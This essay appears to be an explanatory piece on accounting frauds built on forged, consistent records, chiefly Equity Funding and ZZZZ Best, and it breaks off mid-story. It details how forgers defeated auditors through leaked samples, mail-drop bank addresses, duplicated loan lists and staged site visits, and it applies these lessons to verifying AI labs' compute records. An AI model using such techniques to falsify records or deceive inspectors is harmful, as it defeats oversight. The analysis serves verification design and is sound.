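# Accounting frauds built on forged, mutually consistent records, and what they suggest for verifying AI lab records

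## How records are checked, and how a whole set can be forged

In a financial audit, an outside accountant, the auditor, examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the business fairly. The auditor did not watch the company make its sales or pay its suppliers, so much of the work is comparing records, such as an invoice with a contract or a ledger with a bank statement. These comparisons catch honest mistakes and careless theft, but they are much less effective against a company that has written every document the auditor will look at and made sure they match.

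Auditors at five companies, among others, faced forged records. Equity Funding, an American financial company that collapsed in 1973, had invented life insurance policies. ZZZZ Best, a Californian carpet-cleaning company that collapsed in 1987, had invented contracts to restore damaged buildings. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in December 2003, had recorded a bank deposit of almost €4 billion that was supported by a forged letter. The chairman of Satyam, an Indian software-services company, confessed in January 2009 that it had reported a fictitious cash balance, which *Power Point* (Shambora, 2009) put at more than $1 billion. Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020, days after announcing that €1.9 billion in its escrow accounts (accounts in which a third party, the trustee, holds money as security for others) probably did not exist.

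People who design inspections of AI laboratories face the same problem. Suppose an agreement restricted automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. An inspector would want to know what a lab's computers had been doing, and the lab would provide logs, schedules and accounts produced by its own staff and software. Those records could be false even if they all agreed with one another.

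### The trail from a sale to the bank

Suppose a manufacturer reports a sale of €100,000 to a customer called Alder. The auditor starts from the entry in the sales ledger and looks for other records of the sale. These should include an invoice for that amount, an order or signed contract giving the price and quantity, and a delivery note from the carrier. The company's cash book should show a payment of €100,000 from Alder some weeks after the sale, and the bank statement should show the same sum arriving on about the same date.

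Together these papers make up a record set, which is all the documents and data that describe the same transactions. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing to see whether they agree. The most familiar case is the monthly comparison of a cash book with a bank statement. The bookkeeper must explain every difference, such as a cheque that nobody has paid in yet, before the two totals count as matching.

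A sale involves a buyer and a seller, and usually a carrier and a bank, so most documents in the set have a counterpart record, which is a record of the same event kept by another party.

| What the company can show the auditor | Counterpart record |
|---|---|
| Its copy of the signed contract | The customer's copy |
| The invoice it issued | The entry in the customer's own purchase ledger |
| The delivery note | The carrier's record of the journey |
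| The bank statement in its files | The bank's ledger for that account |

An auditor who works from the company's files sees only the left-hand column. Even the items that should originate outside the company, such as the delivery note and the bank statement, reach the auditor through the company, which could have altered or replaced them.

### What one invented sale requires

Under double-entry bookkeeping, a company records every transaction twice, in equal amounts. When Alder takes delivery, the bookkeeper adds €100,000 to sales and €100,000 to receivables, the account for money that customers owe. When Alder pays, the bookkeeper takes €100,000 off receivables and adds it to cash.

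Suppose that Alder does not exist. The bookkeeper can make the same two entries, and they will still balance, because double entry tests whether the two halves are equal, not whether anyone bought anything. It does give the forger a second falsehood to maintain, because, as a lecturer says in the University of Waterloo's *Fictitious earnings*, "there is another side to the entry".

The reason lies in the equation on which every balance sheet rests:

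assets = liabilities + owners' equity

A false profit of €100,000 raises the owners' equity by €100,000. For the books to balance, they must also include €100,000 of fake assets or omit €100,000 of real debts. The sales account resets to zero at the start of each year, but a fake asset carries over, so somebody has to keep it looking real for as long as the company keeps reporting the profit.

At first the false asset is a debt, so the forger has to name a customer who owes it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Follow Fraud to the Likely Perp* (2001) describes the forger's choices through an imagined conversation between a chief executive and his finance chief. An entry in the general ledger alone would disagree with the sales journal and the detailed list of who owes what, so the forger also prepares invoices and shipping papers. He may attach the sale to a real customer, preferably a large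 organisation or government agency that auditors find it hard to get an answer from. Or he may invent a customer, but then the address, which may be a post office box or an employee's home, usually gives the fraud away.

When the debt from an invented sale falls due, nobody pays it. For a while this helps the fraudster. Barry Minkow, the convicted founder of ZZZZ Best, said in a 1992 prison interview that receivables raise profits at once and also "explain why my company doesn't have any cash". But the unpaid amount grows. In *Accounting Fraud*, a worked example by the consulting firm Ankura, an imaginary software company must report 20% growth every year while its real business shrinks. The finance director covers the difference with invented sales to a shell company, which a relative of the financial controller has agreed to own. The last column of the table below shows the running total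 of these sales.

| Year | Genuine sales | Invented sales | Reported sales | Gross margin | Invented debt still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.0m | £0.5m | £2.5m | 60% | £0.5m |
| 2 | £1.8m | £1.2m | £3.0m | 70% | £1.7m |
| 3 | £1.5m | £2.1m | £3.6m | 79% | £3.8m |

By the third year, the shell company owes the firm more than the firm's total claimed sales for that year. Any reader of the accounts would ask why this customer never pays.

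A forger can deal with the unpaid debt from an invented sale in a few ways, but each has a drawback. Cancelling the sale or writing off the debt as uncollectable removes the profit that the sale was invented to create. Sending real money out of the company and bringing it back as the customer's "payment" makes the debt look sound. A Journal of Accountancy article on fraud against lenders describes managers cycling existing cash like this so that invented invoices seem to clear on time. But the company must already have the cash, and the outgoing payment needs its own explanation, such as a purchase from an invented supplier.

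Finally, the bookkeeper records a payment that never came, taking €100,000 off receivables and adding €100,000 to cash, so the sale looks finished. False profit is easier to hide in cash than in receivables or stock. Debts become overdue and stock goes out of date, but a bank balance can stay unchanged without looking suspicious, though the forger may have to invent interest on it.

Satyam's chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, illustrated this with figures from one quarter in his confession letter, reproduced in The National's *Satyam chairman Ramalinga Raju's letter* (2009). Reported revenue was 27.00 billion rupees against a true 21.12 billion, and reported operating profit was 6.49 billion against a true 0.61 billion. Both gaps are 5.88 billion because the invented sales added revenue but no expenses. According to the letter, false cash also rose by 5.88 billion that quarter. Raju's lawyers later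 called the letter a hoax, The Quint reported, though the trial ended in his conviction.

False cash is vulnerable because the bank keeps its own record of the account and can easily answer a question about it. A forger therefore needs false bank statements, and soon afterwards a way to deal with the auditor's letter to the bank.

### Whether the figures give it away

An invented sale can leave signs that don't depend on any single document. The University of Waterloo lecture compares real sales growth with invented growth. Real growth usually costs money because the company cuts prices or pays more commission, so its margin stays level or falls and, if all goes well, more cash comes in. Invented growth costs nothing and brings in no cash, so the margin improves while cash from operations stays the same. The Ankura example fits this pattern, with a steady 50% margin in the genuine business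 and a reported margin that climbs to 79%.

Two accountants, Monhemius and Durkin, are less hopeful. They say that when a scheme overstates revenue and receivables, the account balances change just as they would with real growth, and that the most important thing an auditor can do is establish that the receivables exist. Which view is right probably depends on how thorough the forger is. Inventing only sales distorts the ratios, but a forger who also invents the matching costs and cash can make them look normal again. Odd ratios are therefore a good reason to start asking questions, but anyone who already has doubts shouldn't drop them because the ratios are normal.

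### Asking someone outside

To get beyond the company's own files, the auditor needs an independent source, meaning a person, record or measurement that the party being checked can neither write nor influence. Auditors traditionally reach one in two ways.

Confirmation is a reply from an outside party, such as a bank or a customer, to an auditor's question about a balance or a contract. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, says that the auditor should send the request directly to the outside party and receive the answer directly, so that the company handles neither. The 2001 Journal of Accountancy article describes a case at Coated Sales, an American company that treated fabrics for parachutes and life vests. Its staff had added millions of dollars of false sales to a real customer's account. An auditor made a routine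 call to a luggage manufacturer to confirm an order for 750,000 pieces and learned that the manufacturer had never placed it. The auditor then went through the books and found that half of the receivables were false.

Physical inspection, such as counting the stock or walking round the building, doesn't rely on paperwork. A visit to a warehouse shows that there are goods in it that day, but little about who owns them. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, says that watching people at work provides evidence only about the moment of the visit, and that being watched may change how they do the work.

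Both methods fail under common control, when apparently separate sources answer to the same person or group. The shell company in Ankura's example has its own name, address and owner, but if an auditor wrote to it, the reply would contain whatever the finance director wanted. FTI Consulting's *Fraud 101* treats this as routine, explaining that fraudsters need to control the postal addresses to which confirmation letters go if they are to survive the annual audit. The Journal of Accountancy article also mentions real suppliers who help a friend by sending auditors false confirmations.

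### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement among records is evidence only if one person could not have written them all. Suppose Alder's contract came from Alder, the delivery note from the carrier and the statement from the bank, and the three parties are unconnected. If the sale were false, all three would have had to invent the same story, so their agreement is hard to explain unless the sale took place. If one clerk typed all three documents, the clerk could make them agree whether or not there was a sale, and a fourth document from the same clerk would add no evidence. AS 1105 has a similar rule, that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

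The same standard reasonably does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, since few are, but this leaves forgers a good deal of room. A recent amendment reduces it somewhat, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, such as a bank statement, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test either whether the company has changed the information or the company's controls over such files. Testing the controls is a weak check when the people who run them are the forgers.

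### Two directions of checking

An existence test checks that something recorded is real. A shopper runs one by looking in the bag for each item on the till receipt, and will catch a charge for coffee that is not there. A completeness test checks that everything real has been recorded. A shop assistant runs one by taking each item out of the bag and looking for it on the receipt, and will catch cheese that nobody scanned. Neither test can replace the other, since the shopper could find every item on the receipt and still not notice the cheese.

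Auditors check records in two directions. Vouching goes from the accounts back to the supporting documents, and Becker's *Vouching Definition* describes it as a test of existence. Tracing goes from the documents forward into the accounts, and AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* gives completeness as its main use. A forged record set can defeat both. Vouching an invented sale leads to an invented invoice, and tracing from the company's own papers won't reveal a loan if the company kept no papers for it.

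In 2011, Deloitte, the auditor of the Chinese financial-technology company Longtop, sent staff to banks to follow up confirmations it had already received. According to Deloitte's resignation letter, reprinted in Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff*, bank employees said that earlier replies were false. They reported both deposits that differed significantly from the books and large borrowings that the books left out. According to the letter, the chairman then told a Deloitte partner that there was fake cash on the books because of fake revenue in the past. This is Deloitte's account, and in September 2011 the SEC (2011), the American securities regulator, was still describing its inquiry as one into possible fraud.

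An existence test should have caught the best-known fabrications at the five companies, which were policies, restoration jobs and bank balances. A lab evading a limit on research would instead want to leave work out of its records, and a completeness test for such omissions has to start from evidence outside the lab's own records.

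## Testing a sample of files: Equity Funding's invented insurance policies

Several accounting firms ran existence tests at Equity Funding, the Los Angeles company that collapsed in April 1973. They picked customers from the company's lists, asked for the files and sent out letters. Most of the answers were satisfactory, although by the end of 1972 about two-thirds of the insurance on the books of the company's subsidiary, Equity Funding Life, did not exist. The company's staff usually knew which customers the accountants had picked and often arranged who would reply.

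Equity Funding's main product was a "program" that combined mutual-fund shares with life insurance. The *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, gives the example of a customer who buys $1,000 of fund shares, borrows $400 against them, and spends the loan on the first year's insurance premium. The customer does much the same each year. Robertson's Fortune article *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (1973) explains that after ten years the customer sells enough shares to repay the loans. If the shares have done well, the insurance has cost nothing.

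For each program, a forger could therefore invent both the loan, which Equity Funding counted as an asset, and the policy, which after 1967 usually came from Equity Funding Life.

### Loans that nobody had taken out

Staff first inflated customer loans in the ledger with false entries and balanced them with inflated commission income, with almost no paperwork behind either. Robertson thought that this might have begun in 1964 and had almost certainly begun by 1966. According to *United States of America v. Julian S. H. Weiner* (1978), the Ninth Circuit's decision on an appeal by three of the company's auditors, the government proved that the company began to publish false accounts in 1964.

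Equity Funding and Pennsylvania Life published conflicting figures for life insurance sales in 1966. Equity Funding stated in a prospectus, the document a company publishes when it sells securities, that it had sold $226.3 million of life insurance that year. Most of this was in policies of Pennsylvania Life, an insurer it did not own. Pennsylvania Life's own prospectus reported only $58.6 million in sales through Equity Funding. Policies from other insurers could account for part of the gap, but most of $226.3 million is at least $113 million, nearly twice what Pennsylvania Life reported.

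Pennsylvania Life's figure was a public counterpart record that Equity Funding did not control. Yet no auditor or regulator seems to have noticed the gap until the financial weekly Barron's reported it in April 1973, according to Robertson.

By the end of 1971, about $34 million of the customer loans, or 49% of the total, were false. A year later, $61 million, or 61%, were false. These loans brought in no cash, but nobody outside the company was waiting for payments on them, so they could stay in the ledger for years.

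### Policies that cost money every year

Equity Funding Life sold the invented policies to other insurers. In such a sale, called reinsurance, the buyer, or reinsurer, pays cash at once, takes on most of the risk and receives most of the later premiums. Reinsurers normally paid 100% to 120% of a policy's first-year premium. Equity Funding Life got 180% or more because it promised that customers accounting for 85% of the premiums would pay again in the second year, and that it would make up any shortfall. It kept the first-year premium and received the other 80% in cash. From the second year, it had to pass 90% of each renewal premium to the reinsurer.

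In 1970 investors were avoiding mutual funds, and genuine sales were poor. The group's reported profits rose by 9%, but they would have fallen by 24% without the contribution from Equity Funding Life, which came entirely from reinsurance.

Equity Funding Life received cash for an invented policy once, when it sold the policy to a reinsurer. Every year after that, it had to pay the reinsurer a share of premiums that no customer was paying. It raised the money by inventing and selling more policies.

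A simplified version of the terms shows how fast such a fraud must grow. Suppose the company sells false policies with first-year premiums of $1 million. It pretends that 15% of them lapse after the first year and that the rest continue, and it pays the reinsurers only out of new false sales. For every $1 of false premiums it has already sold, it owes 90% of 85 cents, or 76.5 cents, every year. Each new $1 brings in 80 cents. So each year:

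new false premiums = (0.765 ÷ 0.80) × all false premiums sold earlier

The fraction is about 0.96, so the total nearly doubles every year.

| Year | Owed to reinsurers | New false premiums needed | Total sold so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| 2 | $0.77m | $0.96m | $1.96m |
| 3 | $1.50m | $1.87m | $3.83m |
| 4 | $2.93m | $3.66m | $7.49m |
| 5 | $5.73m | $7.16m | $14.65m |

After the first year, all of the new cash goes to pay for policies invented earlier, so a company that also wants rising profits must invent even more.

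An accountant experienced in insurance audits made a fuller calculation for Robertson. He also started from $1 million of premiums, but calculated the sums insured instead of the premiums. By the fifth year the company would need $250 million of false insurance. In the tenth year alone it would have to invent another $3.7 billion, and the total in force would be more than $7 billion. Equity Funding Life claimed only about $3 billion of insurance in 1972, genuine and false together.

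The actual growth was slower. False insurance rose from about $1.3 billion at the end of 1971 to $2.1 billion a year later, an increase of roughly 60%. The company probably managed with slower growth because it had other sources of cash, including genuine customers and the $55 million it borrowed from the public in December 1970 and December 1971.

The AICPA committee had the bankruptcy trustee's reports from 1974, and some of its figures differ from those in the press.

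| | Robertson, 1973 | AICPA, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| First invented policies | 1970 | 1969 |
| Invented insurance, end of 1972 | about $2bn of $3bn | about $2.1bn of $3.2bn |
| False customer loans, end of 1972 | $74m | $61m |
| All false or inflated assets | about $110m | $143.4m (April 1973) |

By either count, the false assets were more than the roughly $75 million in profit that Equity Funding had reported in its entire history.

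### What the computer did and what people did by hand

The AICPA committee preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud" to "computer fraud", the label used in much of the publicity, because staff made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce the detail behind them. In 1972, for example, staff reran the whole year's journals, policy files and general ledger to spread the invented policies across the months, because a single large batch might have looked suspicious.

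The company's computer listed the invented policies under Department 99. The company attributed the department's rapid growth to "mass marketing", such as sales by post. But it never billed any of the department's customers, and some of the data-processing staff knew this and wondered why. Robertson estimated that at least two dozen junior employees came to suspect that something was badly wrong.

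To keep the ratios plausible, the forgers adjusted the expenses for commissions, credit reports and medical fees to match the false premiums, and recorded deaths and cancellations among the invented customers. The company also paid real state taxes on the false premiums.

Making the paper files was slower. In a small office on North Maple Drive, a couple of miles from headquarters, a few young women wrote applications and health records for the invented customers, apparently without understanding what the documents were for. The office was supposed to produce a file for every false policy, but it was far from finished when the fraud came out.

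Equity Funding didn't have to forge every file in advance, because staff could make one up when an auditor asked for it. Ronald Secrist, the former employee who exposed the fraud, alleged that state examiners who asked for policy files would get 50 genuine ones and another 50 that the conspirators had just created. *In the Matter of The Boston Company Institutional Investors, Inc* (Markun, 1978), an SEC judge's decision, sets out this allegation as Raymond Dirks, an insurance analyst, passed it on to investors. If the allegation is true, sampling made the forgers' job much easier, because an accountant who asked for files and then waited for them showed the forgers which ones they needed and gave them time to write them.

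The forgers also left inconsistencies where they didn't expect anyone to look. A program sold with a policy from Equity Funding Life should have produced matching entries in the books of the insurer and of the group's sales subsidiary, but the AICPA committee found that the false entries didn't match in kind or amount. Until 1972, different firms audited the two sets of books. Haskins & Sells, which audited the insurer from 1968 to 1971, thought the best proof that the policyholders existed was the premium income that kept arriving from the parent, or at least being recorded in the ledger between the two companies. But the insurer and the parent were under common control, so this income didn't prove that the policyholders were real.

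### Letters to the salesmen

One reinsurer, Ranger National, did try to check. Its parent company, Anderson, Clayton, had no particular reason for suspicion, but the parent's president, T. J. Barlow, wanted to be sure that the policyholders were not "fenceposts". Early in 1970, an accountant from Peat, Marwick, Mitchell and an official from Ranger visited Equity Funding Life to examine the previous year's business, which was mostly or entirely genuine. On a second visit, early in 1971, they found problems in more than 20% of the policies they sampled, including some missing files.

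The obvious next step was to write to the policyholders, but Fred Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, had always forbidden this, saying it would "upset the salesmen". Peat, Marwick may not have found the ban very odd, since auditors of life insurers did not usually write to policyholders. A policy is a promise to pay, so an insurer that invents one normally makes its accounts look worse. But Equity Funding Life had a reason to invent policies because it could sell them for cash.

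Peat, Marwick instead sent 66 letters to the salesmen at Equity Funding's branch offices. Forty-nine came back confirming the policies. One participant in the fraud had the impression that head office had told the branches the letters were a mistake and to simply confirm the policies and return the letters. Some branches missed the message, and a few replies were negative.

The company's officials then planned to pose as salesmen around the country while sitting in the Los Angeles headquarters. A colleague would call them on a speakerphone, and they would "confirm" the policies while the accountant listened. Robertson could not establish whether they did it. When the accountants came back later in 1971, the officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left for good.

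The 49 confirmations were weak evidence because the salesmen depended on the company under examination. The other 17 letters, which drew a denial or no reply, deserved more attention. With a quarter of the letters unconfirmed, Ranger had good reason to stop buying policies until it could speak to some policyholders.

### The sample of 2,000 loans

The accountants Seidman & Seidman faced a better-prepared deception in the audit for 1972. Equity Funding had about 20,000 programs but intended to report 50,000. To support the larger number, staff printed a list of customer loans that repeated the genuine ones until they reached the total they wanted. The list omitted the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number.

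Three digits allow only 1,000 endings. In a list of 50,000 loans, each ending would appear about 50 times, so a repeated ending would not be suspicious.

Every line on the list led back to a real borrower with real signed papers. If an auditor wrote to that borrower, the borrower could usually confirm the loan honestly. The forgers' risk was that the auditors might pick the same loan twice. If the copies were evenly spread, a random sample of 2,000 lines would contain only about 60 such repeats.

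The auditors chose 2,000 loans to confirm with the borrowers by letter. Robertson reported that someone in the fraud obtained the sample and ran it through the computer to find the real names and addresses and identify the duplicates. The conspirators then supplied other names and addresses for the duplicates. The AICPA committee heard that the letters for the duplicates went to employees or their friends, who had been told how to answer. According to one story, some of the names came from the guest list for the chief actuary's wedding. When the auditors asked for the papers behind a duplicate, staff looked for another genuine loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged the documents.

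The leaked sample and the shortened numbers both helped the company hide the fraud. It was claiming 30,000 programs that did not exist, but once its staff knew which programs the auditors had sampled, they had to arrange false replies for perhaps 60. The auditors could have found the copies without writing to anyone by sorting the loans by their full numbers, which would have put them next to one another. The AICPA committee considered it customary for auditors to prepare a list of the loans under their own control, with the borrowers' names and full account numbers.

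### What a few direct contacts would have shown

Suppose the auditors had insisted on a proper list. To keep its total of 50,000, the company would have needed 50,000 different names, and 30,000 of them would have belonged to people who had no program. Only 40% of the names would be genuine. The chance that three names picked at random are all genuine is then:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%

With five contacts the chance falls to 1%, and with ten it is about 1 in 10,000, so nobody could keep up a fraud of this size by relying on luck.

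The arithmetic holds only if the auditors choose files at random, keep their choice secret from the company and get the addresses or telephone numbers from another source. Equity Funding's staff defeated the check by learning which files had been chosen and supplying the addresses. Real customers may also ignore a letter, so one missing reply is weak evidence of fraud, and an auditor has to keep trying until it is clear whether the person exists.

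A handful of contacts is enough only because so much of the list was false. If 1% of the names were invented, three names chosen at random would all be genuine 97% of the time, and the auditor would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an invented one. The same arithmetic applies to a sample of computing jobs. Contacting people on the list also wouldn't reveal policies that the company had left off it, as the AICPA committee warned when it suggested that auditors should sometimes write to policyholders.

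### A bank branch that was a mail drop

The insurer's false entries did not match those of the rest of the group, so differences built up. At the end of 1972 Equity Funding Life's books showed $24 million due from its parent. Insurance regulators did not count such debts towards the capital an insurer must hold, so the managers wanted to clear the balance before the year ended. In 1971 the parent had sent the insurer $16 million in real cash and recorded it as a purchase of securities. An auditor looking only at the insurer would have found the money there. For 1972 the managers invented $24.6 million of bonds and said that American National Bank and Trust in Chicago held them.

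Seidman & Seidman sought confirmation from the bank. According to the trustee's report, quoted by the AICPA committee, the conspirators got ready for this by renting an office elsewhere in Chicago under the name "American National Trust". They posted letters to that office addressed to "American National Bank", so that the post office would get used to delivering them. Then they prepared the auditors' request with the office's address on it and gave it to the auditors to post.

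An officer of the company went to Chicago to receive the request. When nothing came for several days, the conspirators feared that it had gone to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it arrived, the officer apparently signed it and sent it back. The auditors had posted the request themselves and received the reply directly, but they had relied on the company for the address. The AICPA committee noted that checking the address was already a normal part of the procedure.

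### Auditors who left questions unanswered

It is hard to say how much of this was the fault of the methods and how much of the people using them. Robertson suggested that some frauds may be almost impossible to detect when they involve top management. The AICPA committee thought that ordinary auditing, done properly, would have given reasonable assurance of finding this one without any special knowledge of computers. But the committee had not studied what the auditors actually did, and two of its five members objected to publishing the report while lawsuits were still running.

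Evidence from the criminal trial supports the committee. In May 1975 a jury convicted Julian Weiner, Marvin Lichtig and Solomon Block, three accountants who had worked on the audits. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions for securities fraud. Block had told junior auditors not to pursue certain areas that involved false information, although they had asked to know more. The auditors' working papers contained no requests to confirm the shares that supposedly secured the loans. Lichtig had bought Equity Funding shares while he was auditing the company, and he later became its treasurer.

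Some of the forgery was also crude. One year, staff added $2 million to the customer loan total without including it in the itemised list. Anyone who added up the list would have found the difference.

But ordinary methods would not have caught everything. Equity Funding's books included $12.7 million due from a Panamanian company and $9.1 million due from one in Liechtenstein. The trustee determined that Equity Funding secretly controlled both companies, and the AICPA committee conceded that confirmation might therefore have failed even with careful auditors.

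Regulators had relied on insiders too. *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (Garrett, 1973) gave a Senate subcommittee an SEC chronology. In late 1971 a lawyer told the SEC's Los Angeles office that Equity Funding's assets might be misstated. The office questioned present and former financial staff, who described only poor record-keeping in the early years. The SEC later found that at least one of these witnesses had withheld what he knew and had apparently tried to make the company pay for his silence.

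### March 1973

Equity Funding fired Secrist in February 1973. On 7 March he told the New York Insurance Department about the false policies. He also told Dirks, on 6 March according to Powell's Supreme Court opinion in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), or on 7 March according to Robertson.

A lawyer arguing the case before the Supreme Court said that some of Secrist's allegations proved true and others false. Secrist had told Dirks, for example, that Haskins & Sells gave up the audit because it disliked what was going on, but an investor who called the firm learned that Equity Funding had replaced it. Secrist's account gave investigators a reason to look, but they needed other evidence to settle the matter.

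On 9 March a Californian insurance official gave the SEC in Los Angeles a weaker version of the story, which mentioned overstated assets but not invented policies. The SEC lawyer who met him suggested waiting until the next year to inspect the company unless the informant could supply details.

Illinois began an examination on 12 March without notice, pretending it was routine. A Californian examiner joined on 16 March. Levin had once worked for the Illinois department and knew that companies normally got a warning, so the pretence did not last long. Over the weekend of 24 and 25 March, employees mixed the false policies with the genuine ones to make them harder to count. At some point they also forged bonds, but apparently never used them.

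Meanwhile, Dirks went to Los Angeles, where several employees supported Secrist's story. He pressed the Wall Street Journal's bureau chief there, William Blundell, to publish it. Blundell refused at first, partly because he did not believe that such a large fraud could go undetected. Dirks also contacted Seidman & Seidman while it was still working on its 1972 audit, as *Memorandum to the President* (Seidman, 1974) later confirmed. As Dirks talked to investors, some sold their shares, and the price fell from $26 to below $15 in two weeks.

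On 26 March Blundell told SEC staff what he had heard. On 27 March they began questioning Dirks and former employees, and the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in the shares. The SEC's suspension took effect the next morning, when its staff were still unsure whether they were dealing with a huge fraud or with people spreading rumours to push the price down.

The company's defence began to fail on Thursday 29 March. The SEC had asked for sworn statements denying the rumours, and the personal lawyer of Stanley Goldblum, the chairman, announced that Goldblum would not sign one. Three young employees went to Seidman & Seidman with details they had pieced together about the fraud.

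California seized Equity Funding Life's offices on the evening of 30 March. State examiners had by then worked there for more than two weeks without finding a false policy. "We had nothing but stories," said Larry Baker, the official who led the seizure. But that afternoon the Illinois examiners had visited the real American National Bank and Trust in Chicago and found that the $24.6 million of bonds had never been there. The auditors had asked the same question by letter, but their letter had not reached the bank.

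Seidman & Seidman's accountants then telephoned policyholders, using the employees' tips to choose names from suspicious blocks of insurance. They reached 35 people, and only six said they had the policies on the company's list. Because the accountants didn't choose names at random, the result doesn't show what share of all the company's policies were false. But within about three days, the calls had produced the evidence that auditors had been unable to get for years because of Levin's ban.

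The accountants reported their findings to the board on Sunday 1 April, the day Goldblum, Levin and the chief financial officer resigned. The company filed for bankruptcy on 5 April. It had been recording false loans for about nine years, since 1964, and inventing policies for three or four.

A grand jury later indicted 22 people, and all of them either pleaded guilty to at least one charge or were convicted at trial. The SEC also censured Dirks because he had passed inside information to investors who then sold their shares, but the Supreme Court overturned the censure in 1983.

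## Visiting the site: ZZZZ Best's invented restoration jobs

On Sunday 23 November 1986, Larry Gray, a partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, toured an office building in Sacramento. His client, ZZZZ Best, said it was repairing the building after a flood, but there had been no flood and the company had never worked there. Gray had insisted on seeing the job. He walked through parts of three floors, looked at the carpet and paintwork, and wrote a memo for his files saying he was satisfied.

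The forgers at Equity Funding had written files and answered letters. At ZZZZ Best, the forgers needed a building to show, so they got access to a real one for a weekend.

### From carpet cleaning to insurance work

Barry Minkow started ZZZZ Best in his parents' garage in 1982, when he was 15 or 16. The company really did clean carpets, but it was short of cash, and local banks would not lend to a teenager. *ZZZZ Best Company, Inc*, a chapter of the textbook *Auditing Cases* that quotes the congressional hearings at length, says that Minkow forged credit-card charges and staged thefts to claim on his insurance. He also arranged to pay Tom Padgett, an insurance claims adjuster he knew from a health club, $100 a week to tell any bank that called that ZZZZ Best occasionally won contracts to repair damaged buildings. Padgett apparently believed at first that this only saved Minkow some red tape.

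By 1985 Minkow and his associates had turned these occasional contracts into a business. Robert Bonner, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Congress the business was "almost entirely bogus", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minkow's Alleged 'Sting' With Crime Lords Told*.

Restoration revenue was much easier to invent than carpet-cleaning revenue because it could come from a few large contracts with a single customer. ZZZZ Best reported revenue of $33.3 million for the nine months to January 1987, with 89% of it, or nearly $30 million, from restoration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Internal Probe Turns Up 'Questions' on Financial Statements*. The company charged householders $39.95 to clean two rooms, so earning the same amount that way would have taken about 750,000 visits.

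| Company | Supposed role | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate Appraisal Services | Customer, awarding jobs on behalf of insurers | Tom Padgett |
| Assured Property Management | Manager of the damaged buildings | Mark Roddy, who posed as its owner |
| Marbil Marketing | Supplier for the restoration work | Accomplices, probably including Mark Morze |
| Cornwell Tools | Supplier of equipment | Daniel Krowpman, according to the indictment |

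Morze was the senior vice president in charge of restoration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Minkow Aide at ZZZZ Best Gets 8-Year Sentence*, he later pleaded guilty to stock fraud, bank fraud and tax evasion, and prosecutors said he had a genius for producing false invoices, ledgers and cheques. His link to Marbil is less direct. *In re ZZZZ Best Securities Litigation* (1994), from the investors' lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, lists him and Marbil Marketing Management as defendants who shared a lawyer.

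### How the invented customers paid

When an invented customer's bill fell due, Minkow paid it himself with a cheque from an account in the customer's name, according to *ZZZZ Best Founder Is Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges* (Flesher, 2022). Flesher calls this cheque kiting, which means writing a cheque on an account that lacks the money and relying on the days banks take to settle it. An auditor who checked would find a payment for the right amount on the due date.

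Kiting covers a shortfall for only a few days, so a large fraud also needs real cash. Suppose ZZZZ Best invents a $1 million job and claims a profit margin of 35%, which is within the range it reported. It pays $650,000 to a false supplier, which passes the money to the false customer. The customer uses it to pay ZZZZ Best, but it owes $1 million and has only $650,000. The missing $350,000 equals the profit ZZZZ Best reported on the job, and unless someone brings in that amount from outside the circle, part of the bill stays unpaid.

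Lenders and investors provided much of the real cash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Probers Still Digging*, prosecutors and tax officials were still going through records from about 70 banks after the trial to trace the $65 million to $70 million that ZZZZ Best had raised over two years from bank loans, share sales and other activities. The work was slow partly because so much cash had moved between ZZZZ Best and its affiliates.

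### Greenspan's six sources

George Greenspan, who practised alone in New Jersey, audited the accounts for the year to 30 April 1986. He contacted Padgett at Interstate to confirm the main restoration contracts. Padgett was by then an active member of the fraud, whereas the salesmen who answered the accountants' letters at Equity Funding only depended on the company.

Greenspan also read the documents for each job and compared the company's financial ratios with those of its industry. He did not visit any of the sites. He told Congress that he was satisfied that the jobs existed "from at least six different sources, including payment for the job". But Padgett supplied the confirmation, and the forgers supplied the documents and controlled the accounts that the payments came from. To use the payments as evidence, Greenspan would have had to find out where Interstate got its money. If Interstate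 really worked for insurers, its bank account should have shown payments from them.

### Gray asks to see a job

ZZZZ Best then replaced Greenspan with Ernst & Whinney, one of the eight largest accounting firms in the world, because its investment bank wanted a better-known auditor before selling shares to the public. Greenspan testified that Ernst & Whinney never contacted him, but the firm testified that it had.

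Ernst & Whinney agreed to audit the year to April 1987 but never finished. Before the share sale it only reviewed the quarter to July 1986, for $5,000 to $7,500. A review consists mainly of questioning management and comparing figures, and the firm warned in its engagement letter that its work could not be relied on to reveal fraud. ZZZZ Best reported $5.4 million of revenue for that quarter, more than the $4.8 million it had reported for the whole previous year.

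*The Gatekeepers Are Still Accountable Even After Central Bank*, which Labaton wrote after representing the investors in court, lists other warnings that the accountants had before the share sale. Each multimillion-dollar contract was a single sheet, on the form that the company used for $100 carpet jobs, and gave no address. Minkow said that the addresses and the insurers' names were secret. ZZZZ Best paid its supposed suppliers with cashier's cheques, which a bank draws on its own funds, and Minkow said that this got him cheaper carpet. Interstate, which supposedly owed ZZZZ Best millions, had a credit rating of $50. Labaton was arguing for one side, but his source for the credit rating is a report in Ernst & Whinney's own files.

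Gray repeatedly asked to see a restoration site, and Minkow and his associates tried to put him off. On 27 October Gray went to Sacramento alone and looked for the building. He picked out a likely one because construction work was going on there.

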